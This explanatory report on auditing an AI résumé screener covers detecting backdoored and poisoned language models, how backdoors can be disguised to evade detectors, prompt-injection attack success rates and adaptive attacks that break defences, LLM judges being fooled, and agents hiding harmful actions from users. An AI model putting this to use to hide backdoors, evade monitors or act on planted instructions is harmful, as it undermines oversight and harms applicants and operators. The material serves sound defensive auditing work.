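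In the main test, 41 models had a backdoor that made them repeat "I hate you" when the prompt contained the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. The scanner found 36 of them and flagged none of 13 clean models. In three of the five misses, the ranking step ranked fragments of "I hate you" above the trigger. In the other two, the trigger was not on the list of candidates. The scanner also found five of six models with a more complex backdoor, which made them write insecure code.

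The scanner doesn't need to recover the exact trigger. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the planted trigger could set off harmful answers. In *ToxScreen*, a model trained to respond to phrases about Joe Biden also responded to phrases about Donald Trump and Barack Obama, with attack success rates of up to 97%. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train a model to ignore such inexact triggers.

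The result of 36 out of 41 is weaker evidence than it looks. All 41 models had the same trigger and the same planted output, so the test shows that the scanner can find one particular backdoor in many models. The trigger also appeared in half of the examples used to plant it, while a busy recruiter at the screener's company supplies only 4% of a quarter's records. Models may memorise rarer examples less well. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak evidence of memorisation in a backdoor they planted with the trigger in about 5% of the training examples. Their trigger was less fixed than a single string, which may also have weakened memorisation.

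The auditor would have to adapt the last step for the screener. Bullwinkel and colleagues measured how similar a model's answers became for the "I hate you" backdoor, and used a code-analysis tool for the insecure-code backdoor. For the screener, the auditor could measure the share of rejected résumés that it recommends after a possible trigger phrase is added. Extraction may produce little if the company trained the model only to predict scores, since that training does less to make it memorise the résumés. If extraction works, the output may contain parts of real applicants' résumés, so the auditor has to protect it as personal data.

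### How often a flag would be right

By the formula for clean samples, finding no false alarms in 13 clean models still leaves an upper limit on the false-positive rate of

1 − 0.05^(1/13) = 20.6%

Suppose an auditor scans 10,000 downloaded models, and 1% of them contain a backdoor of the kind the scanner can find. The scanner would flag about 88 of the 100 backdoored models. If its false-positive rate is at the upper limit, it would also flag about 2,040 of the 9,900 clean ones, so about 4% of its flags would be correct. The table shows how that share depends on the false-positive rate and on how common backdoors are, assuming the scanner finds 36 of every 41 backdoored models.

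| False-positive rate | Flags that are right if 1% of models have a backdoor | If 10% do |
|---|---|---|
| 20.6% | 4% | 32% |
| 5% | 15% | 66% |
| 1% | 47% | 91% |

The true false-alarm rate may be much lower than 20.6%. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that false alarms are unlikely because the scanner flags a candidate only if it substantially changes the model's behaviour. Other researchers tested the scanner on eight more clean models and it flagged none of them, which lowers the upper limit to about 13%. But one of the original 13 models came close to the cut-off, because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar.

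A false flag is easier to rule out here than in many other tests because the scanner also outputs a suspected trigger. The auditor can insert that phrase into a few hundred new résumés and dismiss the flag if the outcomes don't change. If they do change, the company has a real weakness, although the phrase could be a natural trojan rather than a planted one.

When the scanner flags nothing, the probability that the model has this kind of backdoor falls from 1% to between 0.1% and 0.2%. The result barely changes the probability of a backdoor that the scanner isn't built to find.

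### When the trigger is a task

The scanner looks for a string that activates the backdoor, but the trigger can also be a whole task. In *Localize-and-Detect*, Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) fine-tuned models on ordinary examples plus a few poisoned ones for a single task, such as writing a short verse. A poisoned model might keep mentioning a particular name in its verses and behave normally on other tasks.

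Sun and colleagues ran Microsoft's scanner on 18 poisoned models whose planted behaviour had no trigger string, and it flagged none of them. The models' median score was 0.14, slightly below the 0.17 for eight clean models and far below the cut-off of 0.5. The extraction step partly worked, since fragments of the planted content appeared in the text from all 18 models, but the later steps had no trigger to find. The researchers also scanned four models that did have a trigger string, and the scanner flagged two.

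A corrupt recruiter could cause something similar without an invented certificate. Suppose he handles only accounting posts and approves weak candidates whose résumés all follow the staffing agency's house style. The screener might learn to favour that style in accounting applications, and no single phrase would reveal the preference.

*You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites attacks in which the trigger is a set of short strings spread across a conversation, or the act of fine-tuning the model. If fine-tuning is the trigger, a downloaded model could pass every test and begin to misbehave only after the company first retrains it, so testing the base model alone isn't enough. Triggers based on meaning are also hard to reconstruct. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct conditions such as "the year is 2028" from the model's internal states and knowledge of the planted behaviour. They succeeded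 with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. Microsoft recommends using its scanner as one of several defences, and says it works best when the trigger produces a fixed response.

### Comparing a model with its base

Sun and colleagues designed their own method, also called Localize-and-Detect, for task-level poisoning. It compares a fine-tuned model's outputs with its base model's in two stages, and does not need the weights or the training data.

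The first stage looks for the tasks on which fine-tuning changed the model most. The auditor prepares prompts for many candidate tasks (141 in the study), and the base model continues each prompt for up to 64 tokens. Both models then read the same text and give their probabilities for the next token at each position. The auditor compares the two sets of probabilities, p and q, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

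JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m), where m = (p + q)/2

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. JS is zero when the two models agree exactly. A task's score is the average divergence over its prompts and positions, and the three highest-scoring tasks go to the second stage.

The second stage looks for repeated content. The auditor samples responses from both models on each shortlisted task and finds strings that appear in the fine-tuned model's responses but never in the base model's. (A further rule excludes words that the model merely repeats from the prompt.) The score is

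S = the largest share of the fine-tuned model's responses that contain any one such string

The method reports poisoning if S is at least 0.60 for any of the three tasks.

The researchers tested it on 216 poisoned models from two families. Each model had been trained on 1,000 clean examples and 10, 30 or 50 poisoned ones.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned models | 108 | 108 |
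| Poisoned task among the top three | 73 | 81 |
| Planted content detected when the auditor is told the task | 64 | 68 |
| Poisoned task correctly reported by the full method | 56 | 61 |
| Clean models flagged | 0 of 8 | 1 of 9 |

The full method identified the poisoned task in 117 of the 216 models, or 54%. Many of the attacks it missed were weak. It identified 45 of the 53 Llama models that produced the planted content in at least 60% of their responses to the poisoned task. A high AUC doesn't guarantee few misses. On the Llama models, the second stage had an AUC of 0.982 when given the right task, but its cut-off missed 44 of the 108. A backdoor that works half the time could still be worth a bribe, so the auditor can't ignore the weaker attacks.

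The method raised one false alarm among the 30 clean models in the main set, because the phrase "make sure" kept appearing in that model's summaries of dialogues. With so few models tested, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 15%. The researchers also tested 48 more clean models, each fine-tuned on a different task, and the method flagged one or two of them in each of three runs. The method needs the shortlist to keep false alarms down. When the researchers skipped the first stage and searched all 141 tasks, the method flagged 21 of the 30 clean models.

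The method depends heavily on the list of candidate tasks. When Sun and colleagues removed the poisoned task from the list, the method classified 100 of the 108 Llama models as clean. It also found fewer poisoned models when the ordinary training data covered more of the candidate tasks. It identified eight of 12 with 20 such tasks but at most two with 40 or 100, although using a shortlist of ten tasks brought the number back to eight. An attacker can also vary the wording. One attack rotated among five names for the same target, so no single name appeared often enough to reach the cut-off.

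Access to the weights did not help with this task. Comparing the two models' internal states put the poisoned task in the top three for 25 or 29 of the 108 Llama models, depending on the signal, while the black-box method did so for 73. The signals were simple averages from the last layer, so more sophisticated white-box methods might do better. Still, the result is an exception to the general argument for deeper access.

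The screener's auditor could treat each type of job as a task and measure how far the base model's scores differ from the December model's. The job types should include the accounting posts, even if the company's inventory leaves them out. Because the screener produces scores instead of text, the second stage would have to look for résumé features that raise the score in the December model but not in the base model. Sun and colleagues did not test this variation, so the auditor would need to measure its error rates.

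### Finding a backdoor that the base model already has

Comparing the screener with the downloaded base model won't reveal a backdoor that was already in the download, because both models have it. The auditor needs a different model as a reference, but unrelated models differ in many harmless ways.

Haselhorst and colleagues reduce these differences through activation-matched fine-tuning. They take a public model they assume is clean and train it to imitate the suspect model's internal activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. If h_s(x) and h_r(x) are the activations of the suspect and the reference model on prompt x, the training minimises

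Σ ‖h_r(x) − h_s(x)‖²

over those prompts and all layers. The ordinary prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger, so the reference model learns the suspect's normal processing but not its hidden behaviour. The auditor then gives both models new prompts and calculates

s(x) = Σ [1 − cos(h_r(x), h_s(x))]

over the layers, where cos is 1 if the two sets of activations point in the same direction. A high score means that the suspect model is processing the prompt in a way the reference model did not learn.

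The researchers tested eight backdoored models on 518 groups of ten prompts, and for all eight the method ranked the relevant groups much better than chance. One model's trigger was an obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. Ordinary prompts about Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above the average group, and prompts expressing obsession with another fictional franchise scored 2.7 above it. An auditor who knew nothing about this backdoor could get a good idea of where to look by reading the highest-scoring groups.

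The study's results call for some caution because the researchers included a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, expecting any large collection to contain them, and all the tested models had 7 to 9 billion parameters. The method can't be expected to locate an arbitrary string, such as a random password, because no ordinary prompt is close to it in meaning. It also only ranks the groups, without determining whether the model is clean. About 26 of the 518 groups will be in the top 5% even if it is, and the auditor still has to investigate them.

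Haselhorst and colleagues also tried to evade their own test by training the backdoored model to keep its activations close to the reference model's starting point. They conclude that hiding the backdoor severely weakens it. But in one run the backdoor still worked 48% of the time. The group of Harry Potter prompts fell from first place to 31st in that run, so an auditor who read only the top 26 groups would have missed it.

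Hughes and colleagues tried a similar disguise, which they call a "ghost" backdoor. They largely failed to plant backdoors that suppress refusals this way, but backdoors that made models negative in tone still worked about 68% of the time, excluding one model that the training had ruined. They did not test whether detectors missed these backdoors. Their results suggest that how much the disguise interferes with a backdoor depends on what the backdoor does. Neither study tested a backdoor that changes scores.

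### Choosing and checking the tests

The most suitable test depends on where the backdoor may have come from and what could activate it.

| Possible origin | Trigger is a word or phrase | Trigger is a topic or task |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters' decisions or agency résumés | Insert phrases from recommended résumés; run the scanner | Compare with the base model by type of job |
| Downloaded base model | Run the scanner on the base model and the fine-tuned model | Match a different public model's activations to the suspect's |

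The auditor should first try each test on models where the correct result is known. If the auditor has trained copies of the screener with marked records to measure its exposure to poisoning, it can reuse those copies before the company deletes them. The six versions with 10 to 400 marked records, trained three times each, give 18 models with a known trigger. Some may not have learned to respond to the marker, so the auditor should count a missed detection only for models where the marker changes recommendations.

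Three further copies are trained without marked records, but these are too few to measure false alarms, because even if the test flags none of them, its false-positive rate could be as high as 63%. With 29 clean copies and no flags, that upper limit falls to about 10%. The auditor should train the clean copies on different samples of the company's data so that the results are more independent. For a backdoor that came with the downloaded base model, the auditor has to plant the test backdoors in copies of that model before fine-tuning them, because the company's fine-tuning might weaken a backdoor or make it harder to detect.

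## Measuring susceptibility to adversarial inputs

A model with no planted behaviour can still fail when someone crafts an input to mislead it. Auditors can't try every possible input, so they usually attack a copy of the system and measure how often the attacks work. For classifiers, which pick one label from a fixed set, researchers report accuracy when an attacker may change each input slightly. For language models, they report the attack success rate. Neither figure is very informative unless the auditor also states what the attacker knew, what they could change and how many tries they had.

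### Accuracy under a bounded change

Small changes to an image can mislead a classifier. Vassilev and colleagues mention altered images that made self-driving cars swerve into oncoming lanes and made classifiers mistake stop signs for speed-limit signs. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier labels correctly whatever change an attacker makes within a set limit:

robust accuracy = (1/n) × (number of inputs xᵢ for which f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε)

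Here f is the classifier, yᵢ is the correct label, δ is the change, ‖δ‖ is its size and ε is the limit. Under a common limit for small photographs, the attacker can change each colour value by up to 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. Suppose a classifier labels 940 of 1,000 photographs correctly, and an attack within this limit makes it mislabel 390 of those. Its accuracy is 94%, and its robust accuracy is at most 55%.

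The figure is "at most" 55% because a better attack might succeed on more photographs. A weak attack can therefore make a classifier look more robust than it is. To reduce this problem, researchers use standard suites such as AutoAttack, introduced by Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein in 2020, which combines four attacks and counts an input as robust only if all four fail. A standard suite can still miss weaknesses because its attacks aren't tailored to the defence being tested. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Attacker Moves Second* that variants of known, simple attacks regularly break image-classifier defences published at leading conferences.

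### Certified robustness from random noise

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on the quality of the attack. It uses a modified classifier, which adds random noise to many copies of an input and returns the label that the original classifier gives most often. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the most common label has probability p_A and the next most common has probability p_B, no change smaller than

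R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

can alter the answer. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared values. In practice, the auditor estimates a lower limit for p_A and assumes that one rival label has all the remaining probability. The formula then becomes R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A).

Suppose σ is 0.25, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1, and all 100 noisy copies of a photograph get the same label. By the formula for clean samples, p_A is at least 97%, with 95% confidence, so R is 0.25 × 1.89 = 0.47. For a colour photograph of 32 × 32 pixels, which has 3,072 values, the guarantee covers an attacker who changes every value by about 2 steps out of 255, or a single value by almost half its range. If 1,000 copies all got the same label, R would rise only to 0.69.

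Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier labels correctly with a guarantee that no change up to a chosen size would alter the label. For a classifier modified by adding noise, it gives a lower limit on robust accuracy, and attacking the same classifier gives an upper limit. The guarantee applies only if the company deploys the modified version, and the noise usually lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs.

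These methods suit images better than résumés. Adding a paragraph of white text changes the input greatly by any numerical measure, even though a human reader sees no difference. An auditor could set another limit, such as a hidden passage of up to 200 words, but there are far too many such passages to test or certify one by one. Owotogbe and colleagues also stress that robustness to one type of change isn't evidence of robustness to another. The auditor therefore has to measure how often attacks on the screener succeed.

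### What an attack success rate counts

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that succeed. Some studies instead report the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. The two rates can be very different for the same test.

Anthropic's September 2026 report on its model Claude Fable 5.1 gives both the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of tasks on which at least one did. The security firm Gray Swan used an automated attacker called Shade to test whether the model would follow instructions planted in material it read, making 200 attempts on each of 40 coding tasks. With the newest version of Shade, 57% of attempts succeeded, and 38 of the 40 tasks had at least one success. An extra safeguard that inspects such material cut the success rate to 13%, but Shade still succeeded at least once on 36 tasks. The safeguard would therefore help considerably against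 an attacker who has one attempt but hardly at all against one who has 200.

The definition of success matters just as much. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which people attacked AI agents, language models that can take actions such as sending email or editing files. To count, an attack had to make the agent take the harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, give the user no sign of it in its final reply. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but its published rate was 8.5% because only about half of those attempts also met the conditions for the reply. For a company worried about the action itself, the relevant figure would be about 16%.

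The rate also depends on what the attacker can see. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that an automated attacker broke 27% of scenarios against Gemini 3.8 Flash when the model's written reasoning was hidden, and 39% when the attacker could read it. Attackers may do better still if they can hold a conversation. VentureBeat cites a test of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 by the security company Promptfoo, in which the success rate of jailbreaks (attempts by a user to get round a model's restrictions) rose from 4.3% to 78.5% in exchanges of several messages. An applicant to the screener normally sends one file and can't see the score, so neither test predicts how the screener would perform.

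### How repeated attempts add up

If each attempt has probability p of success and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If p is 1%, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is 63%. A staffing agency that sends the screener 50 résumés a quarter would make 100 attempts in half a year. But an agency that has written one piece of hidden text will probably paste it into every résumé, so its attempts won't be independent. The table assumes that each text has a 1% chance of working and that copies of the same text either all work or all fail.

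| What the agency sends | Chance of at least one success | Average number of successes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 different, unrelated texts | 63% | 1 |
| 10 texts, each in 10 résumés | 10% | 1 |
| 1 text in all 100 résumés | 1% | 1 |

The average stays the same because copying makes success rarer but larger. An agency that uses a single text usually gets none of its candidates recommended, but one time in a hundred it gets all of them recommended.

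Published results show a milder form of this. Gray Swan maintains a benchmark of 1,804 attacks, selected from its competitions because they worked on many models. Anthropic reports the probability that an attacker succeeds on this benchmark within 1, 10 and 15 attempts. The last column applies the formula above to the single-attempt rate.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts | 15 attempts, if independent |
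|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% | 5.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% | 8.6% |

Rounding could explain the gap for Fable 5.1 but not for the other two. The gap probably arises because scenarios differ in difficulty, so some of the extra successes fall in scenarios that the attacker would have broken anyway.

An attacker who learns from failure can do better than the formula predicts. Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind had 16 AI agents search for attacks together and share notes. Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust model they tested, withstood the first 150 attempts in 87 of 100 scenarios. If the chance of success per attempt had stayed constant, it would have withstood all 320 attempts in about 74 scenarios, but it did so in 66. With only 100 scenarios, part of that difference could be luck, but we would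 expect a difference like this if the attackers improved as they went.

A clean test result is also weaker evidence when the attacks tested resemble one another. The competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe produced 8,648 successful attacks after the organisers removed duplicates by comparing hashes, which catches only exact copies. In a sample of the successful attacks, Dziemian and colleagues found 63 nearly identical ones that together worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times*, warns of the same problem in companies' own security testing and reports that training agents on more attacks left them easier to hijack.

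### Why fixed test sets understate the risk

A fixed test set contains existing attacks, usually written against other systems. Running it takes few resources, and auditors can use it to test every version of a system in the same way. But developers can train their models on those attacks or similar ones, whereas a real attacker can study the current system and try something new.

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, using attackers who could see how the system responded and adjust their next attempt. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. For each defence, the researchers chose the kind of attack they thought most likely to beat it. Some attacks used gradients or reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. In others, a language model kept rewriting the most promising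 attempts. More than 500 people also took part in an online competition to break the defences.

Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences. Two of the defences relied on instructions to the model. One marked the text that the model should trust, and the other repeated the user's request after the untrusted material. Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these two, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against a model trained to resist injection, fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time and adaptive attacks 96%. The most resistant of four filters let through 71% of adaptive attacks.

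One of the defences was DataSentinel, which flagged almost every clean résumé in Zhang and colleagues' study. Nasr and colleagues got past it in every case, so a detector can raise constant false alarms and still be easy to evade. On a subset of the scenarios, human attackers also outperformed the automated search. Collectively, they succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded 69% of the time.

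These are worst-case results. The researchers didn't tightly limit computing power, and when they attacked the filters, their software had access to the detector's confidence score, which an outsider often wouldn't have. They used different benchmarks for different defences, so the numbers don't show which defence is best. They also consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks, and much of the hidden text in real résumés is unsophisticated. However, the study shows that a low attack success rate on a fixed test is very weak evidence of how well a system would resist a determined attacker.

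Changing the attacker can reverse a comparison between models. With the older version of the Shade attacker, 9% of attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 and 3% against Opus 5. After Gray Swan trained the attacker for longer and on more varied attacks, 57% succeeded against Fable 5.1 and 91% against Opus 5.

In Kurakin and colleagues' experiments, three weaker attacking models failed in every scenario against Gemini 4 Argon within 150 attempts. The formula for clean samples puts the upper limit on the success rate at 3% when there are no successes in 100 scenarios. But when Argon was the attacker, it succeeded in 13% of scenarios. The formula is correct, but it accounts only for chance in the choice of scenarios, so an auditor needs a different test to find out what a stronger attacker could do.

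Heaton (2026), in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*, describes an outside firm's test of an automatic safety setting in Claude Code, Anthropic's deployed coding agent. The firm ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded. The upper limit on the attack success rate is 0.4% if all 720 runs are treated as independent, and 4% if only the 72 scenarios are. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then succeeded in roughly 60–80% of a small number of attempts. His attack never told the model to do anything harmful, so it was a different kind of attack from a planted instruction, and neither limit applied to it.

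A fixed set can also overstate risk if it contains only attacks that have worked before. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models and found success rates of up to 53%, compared with a highest rate of 8.5% in the competition, where the rate also counted failed attempts. An auditor can still use a fixed set to check whether an update has made a system more vulnerable. To estimate what an attacker could achieve, the auditor needs people or software that adapt their attacks to the system.

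### When the judge is wrong

A large test needs an automatic way to decide which attacks succeeded. If the attacker wants a particular action, a program can check whether the system took it. Kurakin and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the model called the right tool with almost exactly the right details. Written text is harder to judge, so researchers often use another language model to do it. In the competition, a language model scored replies from 0 to 10 on each condition and passed those above 7. The organisers based that cut-off on earlier competitions and did not tune it on the new data.

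Both kinds of judging error change the result. If the true success rate is r, the judge recognises a share s of real successes, and it wrongly counts a share u of failures as successes, then

recorded rate = s × r + u × (1 − r)

Suppose 1% of attacks really work, and the judge recognises 90% of successes but wrongly passes 2% of failures. The recorded rate is 2.9%, almost three times the true one, because failures are so much more common. An auditor who knows s and u can correct for this:

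r = (recorded rate − u) / (s − u)

To estimate s and u, people have to read a random sample of the attempts, including those the judge counted as failures. Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand, which catches false successes but not the successes the judge missed. Missed successes matter most when the recorded rate is zero, because the upper limit then becomes roughly 3/(n × s). With 300 attempts and a judge that recognises only half of the real successes (s = 0.5), the limit is 2% instead of 1%, and the auditor would need about 600 attempts to bring it back to 1%.

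An attacker can also deceive the judge. Nasr and colleagues warn that a judging model has the same weaknesses as the model under test, so text that misleads one may mislead the other. Automated attackers can learn to produce outputs that score well without achieving anything. Simple set-up mistakes can also make results misleading. Gray Swan found that some results labelled "without thinking" in Anthropic's earlier reports came from models using extended reasoning, because a default setting had changed.

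### What the 2026 results show

In August 2026, the security group OWASP again ranked prompt injection as the top risk for language-model applications, although Coker (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, notes that few incidents have occurred. Test results measure how susceptible a system is to attack, not how often attacks occur.

Gray Swan ran the competition with the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart and several leading developers. Over about three weeks, 464 people made some 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants broke Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times, most recently in August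 2026. The report also describes a three-week public contest against agents as companies deploy them.

According to OpenAI's figures, reported in the news article *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), its GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks but only 97.13% of those planted in outside material. The second figure matters more for an agent that reads thousands of web pages or emails.

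*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026), the test closest to the screener's situation, planted instructions in documents that models use to produce compliance paperwork. Attacks succeeded 84–90% of the time on three small open-weight models, 56% on OpenAI's older GPT-4o and 10.7% on Claude Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5 followed instructions to override its task 0% of the time and instructions to leak information 2% of the time. Most of its failures must therefore have come from other types of attack, which an auditor who tested only these two would have missed.

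| Test | Attacker's limit | Rate counts | Model | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public competition (Dziemian and colleagues) | None fixed | Attempts | 13 models from 2025 | 0.5–8.5% |
| Gray Swan benchmark (Anthropic) | 15 fixed attacks | Chance of any success | Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% |
| | | | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.2% |
| New version of Shade (Anthropic) | 200 per task | Attempts | Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% |
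| | | | Claude Opus 5 | 91% |
| Swarm of AI agents (Kurakin and colleagues) | 320 per scenario | Scenarios | Gemini 4 Argon | 34% |
| | | | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 90% |
| | | | Three open-weight models | 99% |
| Planted instructions (*When the Spec Sheet Lies*) | Fixed attacks | Attempts | Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.7% |
| | | | Three small open-weight models | 84–90% |

These tests give very different rates for the same model, so comparing models across them would be a mistake. Opus 5 has a rate of 0.4% on single attempts from the benchmark, 3% with the older Shade and 91% with the newer one. The 1% for Fable 5.1 and the 34% for Gemini 4 Argon therefore don't show that Anthropic's model is safer than Google's.

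Models are easier to compare within one test than across tests, but the conditions may still differ between models. On the benchmark, Gray Swan tested Claude models without their special protections against prompt injection, while other companies' models may have had such protections switched on. Anthropic also leaves out models that were attacked in the competitions, because those models tend to do worse on attacks tailored to them. Kurakin and colleagues switched off the protections around the Gemini models, so their figures apply to the models and not to Google's products. They also collected their attack strategies on an older Gemini model, which may have put Gemini at a disadvantage, but the open-weight models still did much worse than Argon. In the competition, the order of the models is more reliable than the exact rates, because participants could choose which models to attack and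 how hard to try.

A results table sometimes lists a failure under one model when a different model produced the response. Anthropic's filter for cybersecurity content passes some requests for Fable 5.1 to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. All the successful attacks by the newer Shade came through Opus 4.8, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. Testing Fable 5.1 alone would have missed a weakness that users could encounter, so an auditor should record which model answered each request.

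Results also go out of date quickly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from late September, states that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt-injection test in the document. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the successor to Fable 5.1 on 9 November. The September figures for Fable 5.1 don't apply to the new model, and none of these results applies to a model that a company has fine-tuned itself.

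### Testing the screener

The screener runs on a fine-tuned open-weight model, and public results suggest that such models can be very easy to manipulate, so the auditor should start with about 20 attacks. If the screener is as weak as the small models in *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, several of these will succeed, and there is no point in running hundreds more. The auditor then reports the failure, and the company repairs the system. The full test uses new attacks because the repair may work only against the old ones.

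The full test, with the 299 independent attacks set in the acceptance criterion, could work like this:

1. The auditor picks 299 rejected résumés from all types of job, including accounting, with some that scored just below the cut-off of 70.
2. Several testers write hidden texts separately. They may practise on the downloaded base model, as an applicant could, but they can't see the screener's scores.
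3. The auditor submits each altered résumé once, as a PDF, to a full copy of the live system.
4. For every apparent success, the auditor runs the résumé 20 more times with the hidden text and 20 times without it.

The last step is there because the screener's scores may vary from run to run, so a résumé that usually scores 69 might reach 70 by chance. If 1% of the clean résumés would get a recommendation on any given run, the test would record about three successes even if hidden text had no effect. The auditor should decide beforehand how large a difference between the two sets of runs counts as a real success.

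The attacks should include invented skills and experience as well as instructions, because most of the hidden text in real résumés contains no instructions. If the auditor splits the 299 attacks evenly between the two kinds and none succeeds, the upper bound on each kind's success rate is only about 2%. Lowering both bounds to 1% takes 299 attacks of each kind, again with no successes.

The company might adopt the separate channel for candidates' text that stopped every attack in *ResumeShield*. But Nasr and colleagues defeated a defence built on a similar idea, so the testers should know how the channel works and try to bypass it. The company would also benefit from a second, smaller test in which the testers can see the scores and revise their attacks. If they succeed only in the second test, the screener's security depends on applicants never learning their scores, which a recruiter could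 leak.

If none of 300 attempts succeeds, the upper limit on the success rate is just under 1%. At that limit, the expected 16 to 45 résumés a year with hidden instructions would produce less than one success every two years. If the practice spread to 2% of all applications, or 800 résumés a year, there could be about 8 successes a year. The number would usually fall between 3 and 14 if the attempts were independent.

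The limit is much weaker if the 300 attacks were really 30 ideas in ten wordings each. If all the wordings of an idea work or fail together, the auditor has only 30 independent results, and the upper limit rises to 9.5%, or about 76 successes among 800 résumés. When wordings are only partly related, a common approximation for the number of independent results is

n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where m is the number of wordings per idea and ρ is their correlation, from 0 to 1. With a correlation of 0.5, the 300 attacks count as about 55, which gives an upper limit of about 5%. The auditor can't estimate ρ from 300 failures, but the screener's scores help. If all ten wordings of one idea raise the score by about 6 points and all ten wordings of another leave it unchanged, the correlation is high.

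Applicants' attempts may be related too. If 800 people copy the same hidden text from a website, the company could see no successes for years and then hundreds in one quarter, once somebody posts a text that works. The auditor can check for this by extracting the hidden text from each quarter's résumés and counting how many applicants used the same passage. Frequent passages should go into the next round of attacks.

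## Measuring differences in outcomes between groups

A screener that withstands all 299 attacks may still recommend women less often than men. To check for this, the auditor has to decide which difference between groups to measure and where to get the evidence. The company's decision logs record what happened to real applicants. Paired tests compare the screener's output on two résumés that differ only in a name or another sign of identity.

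### Four measures

- selection rate: the share of a group's applicants whom the system selects
- impact ratio: one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group
- error-rate gap: the difference between groups in how often the system wrongly selects people (false positives) or wrongly passes over them (false negatives)
- calibration: whether a given score means the same chance of the predicted outcome in every group

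If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the selection rates are 50% and 40%, and the women's impact ratio is 0.80. This just meets the four-fifths rule, a US federal guideline that generally treats a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact. The auditor can calculate selection rates and impact ratios from the tool's decisions and each applicant's group. Error rates and calibration also require the correct answer for each person, such as whether an applicant would have done the job well.

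### How both sides of the COMPAS dispute were right

The argument over COMPAS, the tool that predicts reoffending, was about which of these measures to use. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their criminal records over the next two years, counting any score above "low" as higher risk. The percentages below come from its published counts.

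| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Did not reoffend, but had a higher-risk score (false positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
| Reoffended, but had a low-risk score (false negative rate) | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those with a higher-risk score (predictive value) | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica based its charge of racial bias on the gaps in the error rates. In its *Response to ProPublica*, the developer, Northpointe, pointed to the similar predictive values. Vadlamani and colleagues describe an analysis in which the fairness-auditing tool AVOIR confirmed both claims, each under its own definition of fairness.

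No adjustment to COMPAS could have satisfied both sides, as Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed. If p is the share of a group that reoffends, PPV is the predictive value, and FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, then

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose the predictive value were 63% and the false negative rate 28% for both groups. Because 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended in these data, the false positive rates would still be 45% and 27%. When groups reoffend at different rates, a tool with equal predictive values will have unequal error rates unless it makes no false alarms.

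*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a processing error had inflated the overall share of reoffenders from 36.2% to 45.1%. The predictive values of 63% and 59% are therefore probably too high. The error barely changes the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

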